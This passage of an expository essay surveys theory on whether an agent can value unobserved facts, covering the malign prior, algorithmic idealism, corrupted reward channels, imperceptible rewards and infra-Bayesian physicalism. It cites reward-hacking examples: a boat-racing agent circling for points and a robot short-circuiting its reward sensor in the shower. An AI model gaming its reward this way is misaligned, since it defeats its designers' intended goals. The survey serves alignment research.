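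Some commenters on Wyeth's post would rather change how the agent makes decisions, so that it never gives in to simulators and they have no reason to simulate it. Others answer that the agent needs a prior to work out what situation it is in, and that a malign hypothesis seems to the agent like any other belief about the world. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks a more general argument leads to the same problem without relying on Solomonoff induction. If he is right, switching to a different prior may not help.

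### Algorithmic idealism

All these calculations assume that the agent is in one of the candidate worlds and doesn't know which. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, rejects that assumption. He thinks the basic question is what an observer will see next, rather than which world contains the observer.

Müller starts with the observer's "self state", an abstract pattern that completely describes the observer at one moment. His second postulate is that the chance of each possible next self state equals what a universal method of induction would predict from the current one. In his simplest model, a self state is a string of bits *x*, and the chance that the next bit is *b* is **M**(*b* | *x*), the prediction of Solomonoff induction. This number is normally an estimate of what some unknown world will do, but in Müller's theory it is the objective chance of the next bit, with no underlying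 world that produces the bits.

Something like a world still emerges in this model. Müller proves that for any computable probability distribution μ over bit strings, there is a probability of at least 2^−*K*(μ) that the observer's chances converge to those given by μ. The observer can then treat the program for μ as an external world with simple laws and a simple beginning. Müller calls such programs "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions".

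In Müller's theory, there is no fact about whether an observer lives in basic reality or in a perfectly accurate simulation, and Müller calls the question a category mistake. If the simulation runs without outside interference, it is just as correct to treat the simulated world as standing alone. Switching off the machine leaves the inhabitants essentially unaffected, because what they see next depends only on their self states. The number of simulations doesn't matter either. Müller expects observers to keep seeing an ordinary world, because induction extends the regularities in their memories.

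The malign-prior argument threatens that expectation. If the universal prior gave a high probability to interference at important moments, then by Müller's law observers would actually see interference that often. The prior couldn't be mistaken about simulators, because it would be the law of nature. In Müller's theory, something is a prediction only if it holds for every universal computer. This gives the theory some protection, because the weight of the simulators probably varies from one computer to another. The odds between a real vault and a computed one also vary, so the theory doesn't predict them.

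### Values without an object

If Müller is right, the absolute reading of "real" doesn't refer to anything. *W′* on its own and *W* with a machine running *W′* are equally good fictions, and if a utility function gives them different scores, the difference doesn't correspond to any fact. The relative reading still works as an approximation, because the diamond and the observer's instruments can belong to the same fiction as long as one simple world fits the observer's self state.

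That may be enough for a diamond that somebody will look at. But the agent might pay to seal one in a vault that nobody will ever open. Fictions with and without the diamond predict the same future self states, so nothing determines whether the agent got what it paid for. One can object that under algorithmic idealism such a preference isn't about anything, even though people seem to have preferences like it.

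Müller can answer part of this objection because his theory allows for other observers. If a friend's self state contains enough data about the shared world, what the friend experiences will match what others see happening to the friend. A person who buys life insurance can therefore care about what their family will experience. This answer doesn't help with the sealed diamond, which no observer ever sees.

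Müller's theory also raises a problem for an agent that wants to make things exist. In the theory, every self state exists as a mathematical structure, whether or not anything in our world represents it. Müller uses this to question the case for colonising the galaxy so that more conscious beings can exist. A self state can be any pattern, and one of his examples is a description of the Earth, so the pattern of a diamond also exists before anyone presses graphite into one. An agent that only wanted more diamonds to exist could therefore do nothing to achieve that. It would have to want its own effective world to represent more diamonds instead, and in the sealed vault case it isn't settled which world that is.

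Someone who accepted the theory could treat this as a discovery about which goals make sense, much as an agent that learns about neutrons has to reconsider what it meant by carbon. But Müller calls his model preliminary because its observers can't forget anything, and he has yet to show that an improved version predicts some of the phenomena of quantum theory. Until then, a designer who wants real diamonds has little reason to give up a world-based utility function because of this theory, though using one means assuming that there is a fact about which world the agent is in.

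## Hypotheses and feedback that can carry facts the agent never perceives

A utility function that depends on hidden facts does little to guide an agent whose percepts never give evidence about them. A designer can give the agent feedback about situations other than its current one, tie its rewards to experiments it could carry out, or change what its hypotheses describe. Each method needs its own assumption about how hidden facts relate to something the agent can learn.

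### Rewards that may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward an agent receives as evidence about a true reward that the agent never sees. In one example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In another, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

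Their model starts from a Markov decision process, a world in which the agent sees the current state and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. They add two functions. The true reward function *Ṙ* gives each state a value between 0 and 1, and the corruption function *C*_s turns that value into the number the agent receives in state *s*:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

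*C*_s turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy chosen with knowledge of the world. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds it might be in.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Suppose a vault either holds a stone or has a screen switched on, and the agent receives a reward of 1 in both states. In the designers' world the stone is worth 1 and the screen 0, while in a mirror world these values are swapped. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds. If it spends *n* of 100 steps with the stone, it earns *n* units of true reward in the designers' world and 100 − *n* in the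 mirror world. An agent that knew its world would earn 100, so the regret is 100 − *n* in the designers' world and *n* in the mirror world. One of these must be at least 50, which is half the maximum possible regret of 100. The general proof builds the mirror world by replacing each true reward *r* with 1 − *r* and adjusting the corruption to match.

The two worlds are interaction-equivalent, like the stone and the computed vault. But each hypothesis now directly specifies the value of every state, which removes the problem of decoding a stone from a program's memory. The agent still has no evidence to tell the two worlds apart.

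Knowing that corruption is rare may not help an agent. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds in which the agent can go to any risky state and stay there, at most two states are corrupt, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. In the worst case, both lose 1 − 1/*n* per step in the long run, where *n* is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, each agent loses 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step.

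The agent that maximises true reward fails because, after exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its prior. In some possible world with the same observed rewards, that state is corrupt and has a true reward near 0, while the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. This is a worst-case result, but averaged over its own prior, the agent gets at least as much true reward as any other, so someone who trusts the prior needn't treat the theorem as an objection to the agent.

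Everitt and colleagues also find that choosing at random can help when high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones. If two of 100 high-reward states are corrupt, an agent that picks one of the 100 at random will pick a corrupt one 2% of the time. An agent that looks for the highest reward may go straight to a corrupt state.

### Reports from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if the observed reward is too high, no other evidence contradicts it. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in. Such reports can come from a supervisor who occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, or from stories, which describe events the listener isn't part of.

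The key assumption is that corruption depends on the state the agent is in when it receives a report, not on the state the report is about. Suppose at most *q* states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state. It then learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can receive reports about it in a state known to be safe or in more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward because at most *q* of the reports are wrong. If the agent then maximises true reward, its regret per step shrinks to zero.

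Add an empty vault as a third state, and suppose the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt and that true rewards are 0 or 1. With ordinary feedback, it receives 1 for the stone, 1 for the screen and 0 for the empty vault. Four sets of true rewards fit this, one without any corruption and one for each state that might be corrupt. In one of the four, the screen is worth 1 and the stone nothing. With decoupled feedback, the agent might receive these reports:

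| State the agent is in | Report on the stone | Report on the screen | Report on the empty vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone in the vault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen on | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vault empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

According to the majority, only the stone has value. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, and any other set of true rewards would require at least two corrupt states.

The vote fails if a computer simulates the vault, the laboratory and the supervisor, because all the reports then come from corrupt states and agree with one another. Everitt and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. A truthful report from outside the simulation would settle the question, but the simulation would then be incomplete, because the agent would receive different reports in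 the real and the simulated vault.

The method also doesn't suit errors that stay the same wherever the agent is. If the supervisor mistakes a good glass imitation for a diamond, the reports in every state will contain that mistake, so taking the majority won't correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors probably require different assumptions.

### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

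In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considers an agent that doesn't perceive its reward but can estimate it with an experiment, which may require substantial resources. In her example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria, but she usually won't see the result.

Kosoy shows that letting the reward depend on the hidden state of the world, as Mennen does, can make the problem impossible to learn, even if the agent can't do anything irreversible. Suppose a sealed vault has two levers. One keeps a diamond in the vault and the other keeps it empty, but both produce the same percepts. If the agent thinks each lever is equally likely to be the one that keeps the diamond there, it earns 0.5 per step on average forever, while an agent that knew which lever did so would earn 1.

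Heinisch's averaging method would replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history. This doesn't change the agent's choices, but Kosoy points out that it does change the regret. Both levers would have a reward of 0.5, so even an agent that knew the arrangement would get 0.5, and the regret would fall from 0.5 per step to zero. The agent would still not know the arrangement, but its regret would no longer include the reward it loses as a result.

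Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state gives the probability of everything the agent could observe from now on, for every way it might act. The reward function has to be continuous, so differences that could show up only in the very distant future hardly affect it. It also has to be affine, meaning an even mixture of two states is worth the average of the two. Otherwise the reward would distinguish between the mixture and a coin flip between the two states, which no observation can do.

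She proves that these are exactly the reward functions that an experiment can measure. For each one, there is a policy that eventually stops with probability 1 and a rule for scoring the resulting history, such that the average score equals the reward of the state at the start of the experiment. For the vault, the experiment could be a single weighing on the scale that is right 98% of the time. If the rule assigns about 1.021 to a reading of a diamond's weight and about −0.021 to an empty reading, the average score is 1 when the vault holds a diamond and 0 when it doesn't.

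An experiment can destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and has a closed box containing scrap metal and machinery that it controls with levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal's shape. The agent should look occasionally to learn how the levers work, and otherwise leave the shutter closed and make paperclips it can't see.

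Kosoy also proves an upper bound on regret for agents that can see the state of the world but don't know what it is worth. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can tell the metals apart without knowing which is heavier. The agent uses Thompson sampling and runs the experiment before drawing each new hypothesis. The proof assumes that the expected length of the experiment is bounded and that the agent can't get into a situation it can never recover from.

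States with exactly the same consequences for the agent are a single instrumental state. The real vault and the computed vault therefore have the same reward, and so do the two arrangements of a vault that no action can open. Kosoy intends this, and compares a reward without observable consequences to Alice valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to how the world behaves. Alice's donation is different because somebody can measure how people in Africa are doing.

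For the agent to prefer a diamond to a partial simulation, the experiment would have to expose every imitation the agent might find or build.

Instrumental rewards apply to any world model, because every model predicts what the agent would observe, so the agent doesn't need de Blanc's method for carrying a goal into a new model. But the designer still has to specify the reward function. Kosoy suggests starting with a reward defined in one model and extending it to all instrumental states by looking for the shortest program that describes a suitable experiment. She leaves this for future research.

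These rewards also can't depend on what happens after the agent's death. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can protect a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, being destroyed is a single instrumental state with a fixed reward, whether or not the person escapes. The robot therefore can't consider the person's fate after its destruction when deciding whether to sacrifice itself. Kosoy thinks an outside adviser could help the agent take such outcomes into account, but she hasn't formalized the idea.

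### Worlds and the computations they run

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy later developed with Alexander Appel, changes the hypotheses themselves. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), they object that AIXI describes the world from its own point of view, which makes some strange theories look plausible. For example, if somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera, all its pixels turn black. A theory that the laws of physics change whenever this happens is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "all pixels are black" is easy to describe in terms of percepts. But the same event is very complicated to describe in terms of particles, so a theory that treats it as special should be very improbable.

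A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical history of the universe and the outputs of programs. The agent can be unsure about an output, much as a person can be unsure whether a large number is prime. It represents this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy whose worst case across that set is best.

An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy explains that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output. If somebody enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the display depends on the product, so the universe runs that calculation. The agent uses the same test to find itself. If, under a hypothesis, the world would look different depending on what the agent's program does when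 it sees a red room, then the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

The agent tries to minimise a loss that depends on the outputs of programs and on which programs the universe runs. The loss doesn't depend on whether the agent perceives the results, so a diamond in a sealed vault can matter. This assumes that everything of value corresponds to a computation.

### The monotonicity condition

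Let γ be a complete list of program outputs, and let α be the set of all lists that are compatible with the physical history. Suppose there are only two programs, each of which outputs 0 or 1. There are then four possible lists. If the universe runs neither program, all four are compatible with its history. If it runs one program, two lists remain, and if it runs both, one remains. A smaller α therefore means that the universe runs more. The original theory requires the loss *L* to satisfy

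$$\alpha_1\subseteq\alpha_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; L(\gamma,\alpha_1)\le L(\gamma,\alpha_2)\quad\text{for every }\gamma\in\alpha_1.$$

In other words, running an additional program can never make things worse.

This condition comes from how the bridge transform handles ignorance. Any description of the universe might leave out finer details, and those details might run more programs. An agent can be certain that a program is running, but even if it knows about quantum fields, it can't rule out that something beneath them is running a program. The agent plans for the worst case, in which the program runs whatever the agent does, so preferring that it not run would have no effect on the agent's choices.

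The condition conflicts with common human preferences. It implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that creating a separate world can never be bad overall, even if that world is full of suffering. When a commenter objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy replied that she didn't know how to model people in this framework, though she listed some possibilities. She later called this the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

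Monotonicity is less of a problem for an agent that only wants diamonds. It can assign a positive value to the programs it associates with diamonds, and doesn't need to want any program not to run. But it can't have a utility function like the one that valued a simulated diamond at −10.

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Marcus Ogren presents a way to remove the condition, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. Roughly, the new "conservative" bridge transform keeps the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis allows. The agent can then be confident that a program isn't running, and can prefer that it doesn't run.

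A drawback of the new, conservative transform is that narrowing a belief can add a possibility, when it should only eliminate them. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the result of a certain calculation or about its connection to physics. The conservative transform makes the agent certain that there is no connection, and therefore that the universe doesn't run the calculation. If the agent then narrows its belief to a single result, the transform makes it certain that the universe does run the calculation, which it had excluded before. The original transform includes that possibility from the start.

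Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Researchers still have to define a suitable notion of regret for physicalist agents and prove bounds on it.

### Can a physicalist agent want a real diamond?

A physicalist agent can't prefer an original to a simulation that runs the same computations, because its loss function receives the same input in both cases. Filan asked Kosoy about two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical universe, and one that runs on classical mechanics and simulates a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that the loss function can't really distinguish between them. She said people might find this objectionable, or they might find it liberating because they wouldn't have to know what the universe is ultimately made of before caring about trees and happy people.

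In the original theory, the number of copies of a program doesn't matter either, only whether the program runs. If two diamonds correspond to the same program, making the second one therefore adds nothing. Kosoy argues that there is no clear way to count copies. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies of a program, but it is less clear how many copies run on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

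The designer has to decide which programs to value, because a diamond isn't obviously a program. For an agent that wants paperclips, Kosoy suggests choosing a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined, and valuing computations that simulate a universe with many paperclips. For diamonds, the model could describe atoms, and the program could count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

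The agent could then achieve its goal with a computer. If it values a program that simulates a vault with a diamond, running that program in the laboratory is as good as pressing graphite into a diamond, and probably easier. If its designer wrongly chose a program for classical atoms, the agent may even prefer the simulation, because a computer can run that program exactly, while a real vault follows quantum physics and might not.

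The designer could avoid this by valuing a program that computes the whole universe from its actual starting conditions and counts the diamonds in it. Pressing graphite into diamond would increase the count, but simulating a vault in the laboratory wouldn't. To write this program, the designer would need the universe's exact laws and starting conditions, and a way to recognise diamonds in it. If a machine in a larger world ran the same program, the simulated diamonds would be worth as much as the originals.

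### A guarantee or a preference

The table compares the three approaches on the four conditions for preferring an object to its simulation. "Both vaults" means the real vault and a complete simulation of it.

| Condition | Reports from other states | Imperceptible rewards | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reports reveal true rewards if corruption is limited | An experiment can estimate the reward | The agent checks which inputs its own program receives |
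| Representation | Both vaults can have different true rewards | Both vaults are one instrumental state | Both vaults differ only if the computations do |
| Value | Can differ | Must be equal | Must be equal if the computations are the same |
| Choice | Depends on the prior if reports can't settle the matter | Favours the diamond over imitations that the experiment exposes | May favour an easier simulation |

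An agent that has a preference between originals and complete simulations of them can't always be guaranteed to learn to act on it. Suppose the agent loses 0.3 units by making a diamond and gains 1 unit from the diamond only if the vault is real. Its regret is then 0.3 if it makes the diamond in a simulated vault and 0.7 if it fails to make one in a real vault. Both worlds give the agent the same percepts, so if it faces this choice repeatedly, no policy can make its average regret approach zero in both.

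The conflict disappears if the agent cares about nothing in the computed vault, not even the cost, because making the diamond then gives it zero regret in both worlds.
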